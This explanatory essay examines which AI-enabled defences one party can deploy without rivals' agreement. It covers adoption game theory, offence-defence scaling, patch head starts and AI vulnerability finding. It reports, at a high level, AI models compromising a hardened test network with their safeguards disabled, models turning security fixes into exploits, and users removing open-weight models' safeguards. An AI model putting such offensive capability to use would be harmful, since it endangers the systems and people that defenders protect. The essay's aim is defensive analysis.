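# Defensive uses of AI that one side can deploy without its rivals' agreement

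## What does it mean for one side to defend itself alone?

A unilateral defence is a protective measure that one party, whether a firm, a state or a coalition of states, can deploy without a rival's consent. For example, a company can repair flaws in its own software, and a country can test its own sewage for unfamiliar viruses. Arms control is the usual contrast, because a treaty has no effect until the other side signs it and often has little effect until that side also allows inspections.

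Artificial intelligence has made the distinction matter more. A system that helps a programmer find a flaw in her code can help an intruder find the same flaw. Tools for designing vaccines may help somebody design a pathogen, and almost anyone can now forge a voice or a video. The states and companies that compete over AI don't trust one another much, so agreements to hold back are slow to reach and hard to check. That is why people are interested in what a party can do with AI without waiting for anybody else. What it can do depends a good deal on what "alone" means, and people use the word in several ways.

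### The mutual adoption problem

Take two rivals, A and B, and a tool for verifying that each keeps to some limit on AI development: say, software that lets inspectors monitor a data centre without reading the trade secrets on its machines. If both install it, each gains assurance about the other, worth +3 apiece. If only A installs it, A has opened its data centres and learned nothing about B's, which costs A 1. Whoever doesn't install it gets 0. Compare patching, which means installing corrections for known flaws in one's own software. Patching gives A +2 whatever B does. (The numbers are invented to show the structure, and nobody has measured them.)

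| A's choice | A's payoff if B adopts too | A's payoff if B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Install the shared verification tool | +3 | −1 |
| Do not install it | 0 | 0 |
| Patch its own systems | +2 | +2 |
| Do not patch them | 0 | 0 |

Patching gives A a payoff of two rather than zero in both columns, so A should patch whatever B does. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. The verification tool offers no dominant choice, because A should adopt it if A expects B to adopt, and hold off if A expects B to hold off. The same reasoning applies to B, so both adopting is a stable outcome, but so is neither adopting. Two sides without the tool can therefore remain without it, even though each would prefer that both had it. In this mutual adoption problem, each side waits for the other because the tool benefits its users only if rivals adopt it too.

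Whether A adopts depends on the probability *p* it gives to B's adopting. A's expected payoff from adopting is 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, which is positive once *p* exceeds one quarter. So with these payoffs even fairly suspicious rivals would adopt. But if the loss from adopting alone is 9 instead of 1, which isn't absurd if the tool exposes military data centres, *p* has to exceed three quarters. In general, with a joint gain *G* and a lone loss *L*, each side must put the probability of the other adopting above *L*/(*G* + *L*) to adopt itself.

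Neither side gains by cheating in this game, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does best by defecting while the other cooperates. A could even break the deadlock by cooperating first in full view, since B would then prefer +3 to 0. Real rivals have reason to doubt that their payoffs look like this. B might value a one-sided look into A's data centres at more than 3, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma, and A can't easily tell from outside which game it is playing. A can patch without having to find out.

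Some other defences stall because a party that could deploy them alone doesn't have enough reason to. A country that sequences the viruses in its airport wastewater and publishes the results pays the full cost of a warning that everyone receives. The worry is that each party will hope another pays, not that anyone fears being the only one to act. For this reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called protection against the largest disasters a global public good and wanted an international framework to share the cost.

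### Three questions inside one word

Calling a defence "unilateral" can answer any of these:

- Can one party take the decision alone?
- Does the measure protect that party if nobody else joins?
- Will rivals tolerate it?

Being able to act without a rival's agreement often doesn't mean that the action will work or that the rival will accept it. A company that makes custom DNA can decide on its own to refuse dangerous orders, but its country will be hardly any safer if the customer can buy from another supplier. A missile strike on a rival's laboratory also needs nobody's permission, and it might work, but the rival would retaliate.

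The example of a strike comes from the same paper by Bostrom that introduced the idea of speeding up protective technology. He imagined a future in which self-replicating machines could destroy the biosphere and a few countries refused to accept controls on them. He argued that a powerful nation or coalition might then have to act "unilaterally", by force if necessary. A unilateral defence in the narrower sense acts only on the party's own systems, territory and people, not on laboratories in other countries.

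This narrower definition doesn't settle whether rivals will tolerate a defence. They can't veto a software patch or a sewage test, but they can respond to one, and a defence sometimes looks to them like preparation for an attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. How much it applies to AI defences is a separate question, and we can classify them by who decides to deploy them and whom they protect without answering it.

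### How much each defence depends on other people

Discussions of AI and defence keep returning to the same half-dozen measures. One party can start any of them without a rival's agreement, but the measures differ in what that party gains by acting alone.

| Defence | What a party gets if nobody joins | What others add | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching: installing corrections for software flaws | Its own machines no longer have the flaw | Safer suppliers and partners | Works alone |
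| Infrastructure hardening: making power, water and communications harder to break and quicker to restore | Its own services keep running | Steadier cross-border links | Works alone |
| Biosurveillance: continuous testing of people, wastewater or air for signs of an outbreak | Warning once the pathogen has arrived | Warning before it arrives | Works better as others join |
| Deepfake detection: software that estimates whether a recording is synthetic | A filter for its own staff or users | Samples of new forgeries, fewer unfiltered channels | Works better as others join |
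| Synthesis screening: checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers, before making the material | Its own products stay out of an attacker's hands | Fewer places for a refused customer to go | Needs nearly everyone |
| Provenance: a verifiable record of where an image, recording or text came from and how it changed | Proof that its own material is genuine | A reason to suspect material with no record | Needs nearly everyone |

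The boundaries of defending alone are rough, because even patching depends on others. In most cases, the software's maintainer has to release a correction (an upstream fix) before anyone can install it. But the maintainer is not a rival and usually has its own reasons to write the fix. Once a firm installs the fix, it has closed that hole on its own machines, whether or not its competitors have done the same.

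Screening is at the other end because an attacker can choose the supplier. Suppose nine suppliers in ten screen perfectly. An attacker who picks one at random fails nine times in ten. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts, with no penalty for a refusal, fails only if all ten suppliers screen, which has a probability of 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen never fails. The few suppliers that don't screen therefore matter much more than their share of the market suggests. It also matters whether anybody reports refused orders.

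A newspaper can use provenance technology to sign its photographs, which lets readers check them without any competitor's help. But the newspaper can't make a missing signature suspicious on its own. As long as most genuine photographs are unsigned, viewers can't infer anything from a missing signature, and forgers have no reason to worry about lacking one. Provenance therefore belongs in the "works alone" group when used to prove one's own statements genuine, but in the last group when used to expose other people's lies.

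Protection also doesn't always rise in proportion to the number who take part. In *d/acc* (2025) Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, imagines a pandemic in the year 2042. People carry pocket air testers; some 60% of them put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive, and the disease disappears within two months. The arithmetic behind a story like this is simple. Let each case infect *R* other people on average, so that an outbreak shrinks when *R* is below 1. If a share *c* of the population complies, and those who comply infect nobody, *R* falls to (1 − *c*)*R*. With *R* at 2, 60% compliance brings it down to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. With 30% compliance it is 1.4, and the outbreak keeps growing, only more slowly. Half the participation buys a good deal less than half the result. (Buterin's fictional city also has heavy air filtering,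 which had already brought transmission down before anyone put on a mask.)

Patching, air filters and a government's own sewage tests have no obvious threshold of this kind. If a defense does have one and a party can't reach it alone, that party needs others to take part, which makes the defense closer to the verification tool than to the patch.

### The answer changes with the party

Whether a measure counts as one side defending itself alone depends on who that side is. In the pandemic story, a single citizen who stays home has almost no effect on the epidemic, but a government that gets 60% of its citizens to stay home stops the epidemic in its own country, at least until an infected traveller arrives.

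Synthesis screening works better when the side adopting it is larger. A lone firm that screens pays for the checks and may lose impatient customers to competitors that don't. A state can require every supplier on its territory to screen, which removes the disadvantage against domestic competitors, though customers can still order from abroad. A coalition that contains most of the world's suppliers can do much better, but how much better depends on the threat. Bostrom was pessimistic about the worst threats. He doubted that most countries would gain much safety by outlawing a self-replicating weapon if a few less scrupulous ones kept developing it, so a ban on such a weapon may need to include every country.

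Patching, by contrast, is simplest for a firm, which owns its machines and employs the people who maintain them. A state can decide on a national patching programme without consulting foreign rivals, but it needs the cooperation of the hospitals, banks and water companies that own most of the computers it wants to protect. Buterin suggests addressing this by making the owners or operators of equipment legally liable if an AI hijacks it and uses it in a catastrophe. That would give thousands of owners a reason to secure their own systems without officials having to visit them. He warns against imposing liability everywhere, because the fear of lawsuits keeps small innovators out. Militaries, which he thinks are the most likely source of a disaster, would be beyond the reach of such suits anyway.

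A firm has little reason to pay for biosurveillance, because most of the benefit goes to people who never buy anything from the firm. For a state, those people are citizens, so it can count their benefit as its own and may pay for biosurveillance out of self-interest.

A coalition widens the range of possible defenses further, but its members have to agree with each other, so the mutual adoption problem reappears inside it. Allies are better placed to solve this problem than enemies are. With the payoffs in the table above, they need only believe that their partners will join with a probability above one quarter, and long-standing allies can often be much more confident than that. But they can't make their rivals join, so a measure that needs nearly everyone remains out of reach for a coalition as long as the people outside it matter to the outcome.

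### Where the idea comes from

People have long tried to make the world safer by spreading defences. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* starts with the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States period, who developed techniques of defensive warfare and took them to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

The modern term is Bostrom's. He started from a doubt about bans: a technology with large commercial potential will probably get built somewhere, and for the most dangerous ones a single breach could be terminal. What remains within human power is the speed at which different technologies arrive, and perhaps their order. He called the resulting policy *differential technological development*: slow the dangerous technologies, and speed up the beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biology that meant vaccines, antiviral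 drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, ahead of the weapons they would have to meet. (Sandberg's chapter dates the idea to Bostrom's work of 2014, but the term is already there in 2002.)

Bostrom noted in passing that how far "we" can affect the order in which technologies are developed depends on how we define "we". Anybody with a laboratory can speed up a technology, but slowing one down requires stopping everybody else's laboratory too. He also didn't think that national effort would be enough. Because of the danger of arms races, the same paper recommends moving gradually from security through "unilateral strength" to an integrated international system.

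Sandberg's history of attempts to restrain technology supports this asymmetry. He finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Nuclear weapons depend on rare materials that governments can guard, and human reproductive cloning has hardly any customers. Bans tend to fail when the technology is light and portable and many people want it. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but the code spread abroad anyway. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. The cases are hand-picked, so they show that these patterns exist but not how often they hold.

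Twenty years after Bostrom's paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, expanded the idea into advice for people who fund and regulate research. Their main recommendation, in the working-paper version, is to use "risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". They distinguish technologies that make a risky technology safer, technologies that defend against it, and technologies that replace it, as low-emission energy replaces coal. Most of the defences in the table are of the second kind, technologies that defend against a risky one. This approach requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and to be able to change when it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible.

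*Racing through a minefield* (Holden Karnofsky, 2022) applies the argument to AI developers. It describes a race in which some companies and governments are cautious and others are not, and an incautious one could cause a catastrophe for everybody. By *defensive deployment*, Karnofsky means that a cautious developer should release powerful systems only once it has good grounds to think them safe, and should then release them urgently so that they can help against the systems that less careful developers build. His simplest example is software security. If people everywhere use AI to find and repair flaws, a dangerous AI of similar power will have fewer to exploit.

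That example depends on two conditions. First, the cautious side must get a capability some time before attackers get an equivalent one; if the attackers get it first, they are the ones with reason to hurry. Second, a developer can decide by itself to release a repair tool, but protection "everywhere" depends on how many people run it. Karnofsky listed the tactic beside safety research, deals to avoid races, and global monitoring of dangerous projects, and didn't present it as enough by itself.

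Buterin introduced the slogan for this idea, "d/acc", in *My techno-optimism*, published in late November 2023. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a 10,000-word response to a similarly titled manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The *d* stood for defensive, decentralised or differential, and *acc* for acceleration. Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc*, gave the full name as decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. This means building technology that shifts the balance between attack and defence towards defence, without giving more power to a central authority.

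The second half of that definition excludes a fair number of unilateral defences. For example, a state could record everything its citizens do in order to catch anyone making a pathogen. This would need no rival's consent and might well work, but Buterin would consider it a bad trade-off because central authority is often itself the source of the danger. Others support defensive acceleration without the decentralisation, often under the spelling "def/acc". The British technology adviser Matt Clifford interprets it as building the infrastructure for "the future where our values win", which a rival government might reasonably not see as purely defensive.

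Buterin has also conceded that building defences may not be enough. The objection he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who told him that superintelligence is perhaps only a few years away, so harmful technology must be slowed as well as beneficial technology sped up. His reply included a sketch of a mechanism for cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. International bodies would control the mechanism, so one side could not use it alone.

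Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make the plainest statement about acting alone in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They write that accelerating beneficial applications "can often be done unilaterally", whereas delaying dangerous capabilities "may need consensus". Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the reasoning. If anyone makes a breakthrough, the world has it, so a person who wants to hold it back must persuade every capable developer, and when one investor withdraws another may step in. A person who wants to bring it forward can just start work. The *Appendices* adds that speeding things up is more cooperative, since almost everybody will welcome a useful tool while somebody always resents a delay.

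The argument is a good one about building tools, though uncomfortably it also applies to attack tools, whose developers don't need a consensus either. It doesn't show that a tool will protect a side that uses it alone. The applications that Forethought wants to speed up include information security and AI-assisted biosurveillance, but also automated negotiation and treaty verification. One research group could build an excellent verification tool next year without anyone's agreement. The rivals would then be in the same position as A and B in the table, where each gains 3 if both install the tool and loses 1 if it installs the tool alone. The group could, on its own, make the tool easier to install or make it leak fewer secrets, which would reduce the trust the rivals need. That would help, but both rivals would still have to install the tool to benefit, whereas a patch benefits a party that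 installs it alone.

Even when a defence works without rivals' agreement, building the tool is not enough. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange (2025) criticises developers of AI tools for biology who promise faster vaccines and post their code online without asking whether a vaccine developer wants the tool, could install it within a month, or already has something better. He recommends involving defenders from the first prototype, giving them access to the best models before other people, and then measuring the result. Researchers already run randomised trials to see how much a language model helps undergraduates with laboratory biology, and he would like the same trials run on the experts whose job is to stop outbreaks.

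## Does AI help defenders more than attackers when both have it?

When a firm and its attackers both use AI to look for flaws in the firm's software, the outcome depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what the defender must spend to stop them. This balance can shift simply because both sides do more of what they were already doing, though people often talk as if it were fixed for each technology. AI lets both sides search much more for the same money.

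### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, built a small mathematical model of this. A piece of software contains *N* flaws. The attacker and the defender each search it, and each unit of effort turns up one flaw at random. If the defender finds a flaw, the attacker can no longer use it. The attacker keeps only the flaws that it found and the defender missed, which are its zero-days. With attacker effort *A* and defender effort *D*, neither larger than *N*, the expected number of zero-days is

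*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

or the number of flaws the attacker found times the share that the defender missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, it comes out like this:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
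| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds, and more searching helps it. But the stock of flaws is finite, and once each side has found more than half of them, the defender already knows about most of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It also appears in the effort the attacker needs. To get one zero-day on average, the attacker needs 2 units of effort if the defender uses 5, and 10 units if the defender uses 9, while no amount is enough if the defender uses 10.

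A better search tool works like extra effort for both sides, so the same improvement in AI could hurt defenders now and help them later. The turning point depends on *N*, which nobody knows for real software. In late October, after a burst of critical disclosures that people were calling "Black October", Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the count of known vulnerabilities was rising exponentially and would take a long time to level off. This is weak evidence that software is still some way from running out of flaws, because a count of known vulnerabilities doesn't show how many are left.

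For simplicity, the model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the race, and that each unit of effort yields as much as the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that allowing for correlation or for diminishing returns doesn't remove the pattern. Correlation helps the defender, who can fix any flaw that both sides find. If both ran the same tool and it always found the same flaws in the same order, an attacker who searched no harder than the defender would end up with no flaws to exploit.

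Researchers have long disagreed about how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers seldom rediscover a flaw that defenders have found, so hunting for flaws does defenders little good. AI may be making rediscovery more common. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security expert Himanshu Anand's view that people who find a flaw can no longer assume nobody else has spotted it. If he is right, each flaw that defenders fix is more likely to be one an attacker was about to use, and fixing the remaining flaws is more urgent than it used to be.

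Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automation to favour defence decisively in the long run only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduce new ones. Defenders also have to make the effort to look. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag in security, objects that the scaling result assumes companies will actually invest. In the ten-flaw model, an attacker who spends 9 units against a defender who spends 1 can expect to find about eight zero-days.

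The optimistic half of the pattern also depends on there being a finite set of weaknesses that a defender can cover completely. That is probably not true of missile defence. If each interceptor destroys its target nine times in ten, ten interceptors against ten missiles let one through on average, and a hundred against a hundred let ten through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to form a complete barrier, since the interceptors would get in each other's way, so growth in both arsenals keeps favouring the attacker.

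Biology may be closer to missile defence than to software security. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may add to it. So a finding that AI helps defenders with software flaws is not a reason to expect the same with pathogens.

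### One weakness against all of them

A familiar opposing argument in computer security is that a defender must cover every weakness, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose a large program has 1,000 flaws and the attacker finds half of them. If the defender also finds half, the attacker can expect to have 250 zero-days. If the defender finds 990, the attacker can expect 5, which is a large improvement by Garfinkel and Dafoe's measure. But the attacker still has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of having found at least one of the ten remaining flaws. If one flaw is enough to steal what it wants, the attacker is hardly worse off than before.

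So the two arguments are compatible. Under both, complete coverage defeats the attacker, but under the single-weakness argument, near-complete coverage may not. That argument holds when one flaw is enough for the attacker to reach its goal and failed attempts don't set the attacker back.

The defenders of a well-run network try to break both conditions. They put several barriers between the outside and anything valuable, and they watch for people trying to cross them. An intruder then has to get past every barrier without setting off a single alarm. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) studies this case and finds that the outcome is very sensitive to the relative speed of the two sides.

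Rough arithmetic shows why. An intruder might need as long to get past one barrier as the defender needs, on average, to notice an intruder there. If detection is equally likely at every moment, the intruder gets past unnoticed about 37% of the time. With seven such barriers, about one attempt in 1,100 succeeds, and a thousand attempts have roughly a 60% chance of producing at least one success. If AI doubles the intruder's speed but leaves detection unchanged, the intruder gets past each barrier about 61% of the time and all seven about 3% of the time. About 30 attempts then have the same chance of producing at least one success as a thousand did before. To restore the original odds, the defender must double either the number of barriers or the speed of detection.

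Defenders, unlike attackers, can slow everything down, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by locking accounts after failed logins. Attackers also often move more slowly than they could to avoid setting off an alarm, which wastes some of the speed that AI gives them.

Recent evidence covers how well defenses block attacks better than how well they detect them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with serious protections and no deliberately planted route in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

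That is a bad result for anyone relying on barriers alone. But the models faced almost exactly the conditions under which an attacker needs only one way in. The network had only automated protection on its machines, with no security team or AI to respond to an intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, one important Windows protection was also off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team.

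Across a whole country, an attacker can also choose among victims. *The dual-use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that offence scales across weak targets, while a defence has to work in each messy environment. Clem Delangue, who runs the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues nearly the opposite in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, saying that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

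Delangue's point is strongest for an upstream fix, which a maintainer writes once for everybody. Papadatos is talking about the next step, when each hospital has to install the fix on its own machines. Some of those machines probably run equipment that the hospital can't easily switch off. A country with excellent upstream fixes can still have many exposed hospitals.

### Getting the capability first

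Everything so far assumes that both sides get equally good AI at the same time. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that it probably isn't very useful to settle which side the balance favours, since the aim is to push it towards defence either way. One way to do that is to give defenders a new capability before attackers have it. Karnofsky's idea of defensive deployment depends on this head start.

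Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* why people should plan to use that time. Most strategies for managing AI risk try to control which systems developers build and how those systems spread. This gets harder as the number of developers grows, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Bernardi and colleagues recommend also working on "societal adaptation", which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Patching software, for example, leaves criminals fewer vulnerabilities to exploit with a hacking model, even though it doesn't stop them from getting one.

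Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, makes a similar case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She thinks making good use of "adaptation buffers" is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop sufficiently advanced AI from spreading. A buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and the point at which it becomes widely accessible, during which society builds up resilience (*Helen Toner*, interview, The Cognitive Revolution). The argument for nonproliferation, which Toner describes as a common line of thought in AI safety, is that such AI will make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, and that enough people in the world would do it.

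A buffer can run out before defenders have used the new tool, so some proposals set out who should get it early. Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) call this "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They want developers to share lower-risk cyber capabilities as widely as possible, control access to medium-risk ones while giving certain defenders priority, and deny access to the riskiest ones by default, with exceptions for a few defenders. A developer can do this without its rivals' consent, but only with its own models.

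Two large developers have since tried it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of companies early use of a model that finds software flaws, and OpenAI gives vetted defenders tiered access through a broader programme. In Lawfare in 2026, people behind the IAPS report complained that neither company had a concrete plan for using that access to protect the organisations that need it most. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* adds that Glasswing's launch partners were a dozen major technology firms, while federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved. That choice is defensible, since a fix to a widely used operating system reaches far more people than a fix to one water company's network, but it leaves the water company's own software unchecked.

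R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* objects to holding models back at all. It argues that attackers will keep working to get powerful AI whatever American companies release, so every month that a bank or hospital waits for the best tools is another month of vulnerability. Whether this is right depends on how long attackers have to wait.

### How long the head start lasts

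Researchers usually estimate the wait by comparing closed models, available only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify. A developer can monitor a closed model's users and ban some of them, but it can't do this with an open-weight model, and users can often remove that model's safeguards. Attackers do use such software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

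Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test scores into a single index of general capability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used this index to compare the best open and closed models. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) later used a version that covers only cyber skills. For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers gave two Chinese open-weight models 70 short hacking tasks and some long simulated attacks, then looked for closed models that had done about as well.

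| Source | Date of estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released January–September 2025 | Cyber skills | 6–10 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

AISI's July figure is a range partly because the gap varies with the kind of task. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February. On a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network, it got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched the February model's.

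The October estimate is for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. It suggests that the gap isn't vanishing, but it doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch and AISI use different tests. Closed models had taken an unusually large step in April, and AISI had warned that its July result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat that step. Later that month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that another new Chinese model was well below the newest closed ones.

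All these numbers could be off by a lot. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Other evidence suggests the gap is smaller. In simulated break-ins run by the evaluation company Vals, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model achieved 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which cites a WIRED story. An attempt cost two or three dollars with DeepSeek and 17 to 46 dollars with OpenAI's model. An attacker could therefore make several attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger, which helps a lot when failure has no penalty.

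The lag can also shrink without much warning. Z.ai says on its page for *GLM-5.3* that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, that all the gains came from further training, and that cyber skills developed faster than the company expected. According to Axios, Z.ai was setting up its own differential access in August 2026 that would let only selected security partners use the model, in controlled environments.

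### What four or seven months can buy

Suppose that defenders get a model which finds every flaw in some body of software at once, and that maintainers release the upstream fixes the same day. Users install the fixes gradually, with a half-life of *h* months: half the affected machines have them after *h* months, three quarters after 2*h*, and so on. Attackers get an equivalent model after *L* months. The share of machines still exposed at that moment is

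2^(−*L*/*h*)

With a half-life of three months, that is about 40% for a head start of four months and 20% for one of seven.

| Half-life of installation (*h*) | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months | Exposed after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 31% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% | 56% |

(The half-lives are illustrative; measured installation times vary a great deal between kinds of equipment.)

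Only the ratio of *L* to *h* matters, so installing fixes twice as fast helps as much as doubling the head start. This favours a party acting alone, because it can reduce *h* by installing fixes faster, at least on its own machines, even though it can't stop another capable developer from ending the head start by publishing an equivalent model. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organisations go further and use AI agents to find and patch flaws in the software they run, including other companies' products, without waiting for the vendor.

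When an attacker needs only one exposed machine, a firm can be at high risk even if only a small share of its machines is exposed. If a firm has ten machines with the same flaw, and each independently has a 20% chance of still being exposed, there is an 89% chance that at least one is.

The formula also understates exposure in several ways. Defenders won't find every flaw at once. If they find 80% of the flaws and the attackers' model later finds the rest, exposure after seven months at a three-month half-life is 36%, not 20%. Maintainers need time to write fixes, and each month they take shortens the head start by a month. Some machines will never get the fix because nobody maintains them, so actual exposure levels off well above zero.

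*L* may be shorter than the comparisons of models imply. If a spy steals the model's weights a month after the defenders get it, *L* falls to one month, which leaves 79% of machines exposed at the same half-life. A rival state may have had an equally good model of its own from the first day, in which case *L* is zero and the exposed share starts at 100%, then falls as defenders patch. This is the case that matters most between great powers, and lag figures for open-weight models don't measure it.

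A fix can also reveal the flaw it corrects. An attacker who compares the old code with the new can often work out what was wrong, and so may not need a model good enough to find the flaw unaided. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could do this with fixes to the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. Anthropic reported similar results with its own models on both Firefox and Windows in June 2026. Defenders' head start on such a flaw lasts only from when they discover it until the fix becomes public, and users are then exposed until they install it.

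Finally, programmers keep adding flaws as they write new code. If they add 100 a month, and defenders find each one immediately but users install the fixes with a half-life of three months, the number of unpatched flaws settles at an average of about 430 per machine (100 × 3 / ln 2), however long the head start was. Better models will presumably also find flaws in old code that earlier ones missed, so with each generation defenders will again have to patch flaws before attackers exploit them. With new code, a developer with early access can at least avoid the wait for users to install fixes by running the model before release and removing the flaws it finds.

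## Can AI find and fix software flaws before attackers use them?

Finding a flaw protects users only if somebody then confirms that it is real, reports it to the software's maintainers, and writes and releases a fix, and users install the new version. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than it has sped up these later steps. How much a party gains from AI therefore depends on who does the remaining work, and a large software company is far better placed to do it than a volunteer project.

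### From a suspected flaw to a released fix

A model looks for flaws much as a human security researcher does. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a tool that reads source code and follows data from one file to the next, whereas older scanners compare code with a list of known bad patterns. For each suspected flaw, the tool reports its confidence, the likely severity, and how to reproduce and patch the flaw.

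Some guesses take very little effort to test. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists a flaw in OpenSC, smart-card software that copied text of any length into a 32-byte space. If the text is 40 bytes long, the last eight bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. An automatic memory checker reports the error as soon as it happens, so a model can try thousands of inputs and keep the ones that trigger a report. A missing permission check triggers no report, because the program does exactly what its code tells it to. To recognise that flaw, the model or a person has to know who was supposed to have access.

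Confirming a flaw means reproducing it and then checking whether an attacker could reach it. For example, if a program crashes on a malformed settings file that only the machine's owner can edit, the crash is a bug but probably not a vulnerability.

The later steps take people's time. cURL, a program for transferring data, runs on most of the world's phones, cars and servers. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2025), described in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* how its security team of seven handled three or four reports a week. Somebody answered within about an hour, and several members then spent hours or days on the claim. They dismissed most reports. For the few valid ones, they agreed on a severity with the reporter, wrote a first patch and prepared a public notice with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in the international register. Reporters usually keep a flaw secret for 90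 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, to give users time to update.

Suppose a project can fix ten flaws a month and used to learn of ten. If a model now finds a hundred a month, the project still fixes ten, and its backlog grows by ninety every month. (In practice the maintainers would fix the worst ones first, which helps, provided that they can tell which those are.)

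### From a contest to working programmes

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested whether machines could find and patch software flaws without human help. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, autonomous systems from seven teams searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied 11 patches for those.

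The contest produced an impressive four patches for every five planted flaws found, but it tested finding, confirming and repairing flaws under controlled conditions. The organisers knew what they had planted and could check each repair against it. No team had to persuade a busy maintainer that a report deserved attention, or get a patch into a release.

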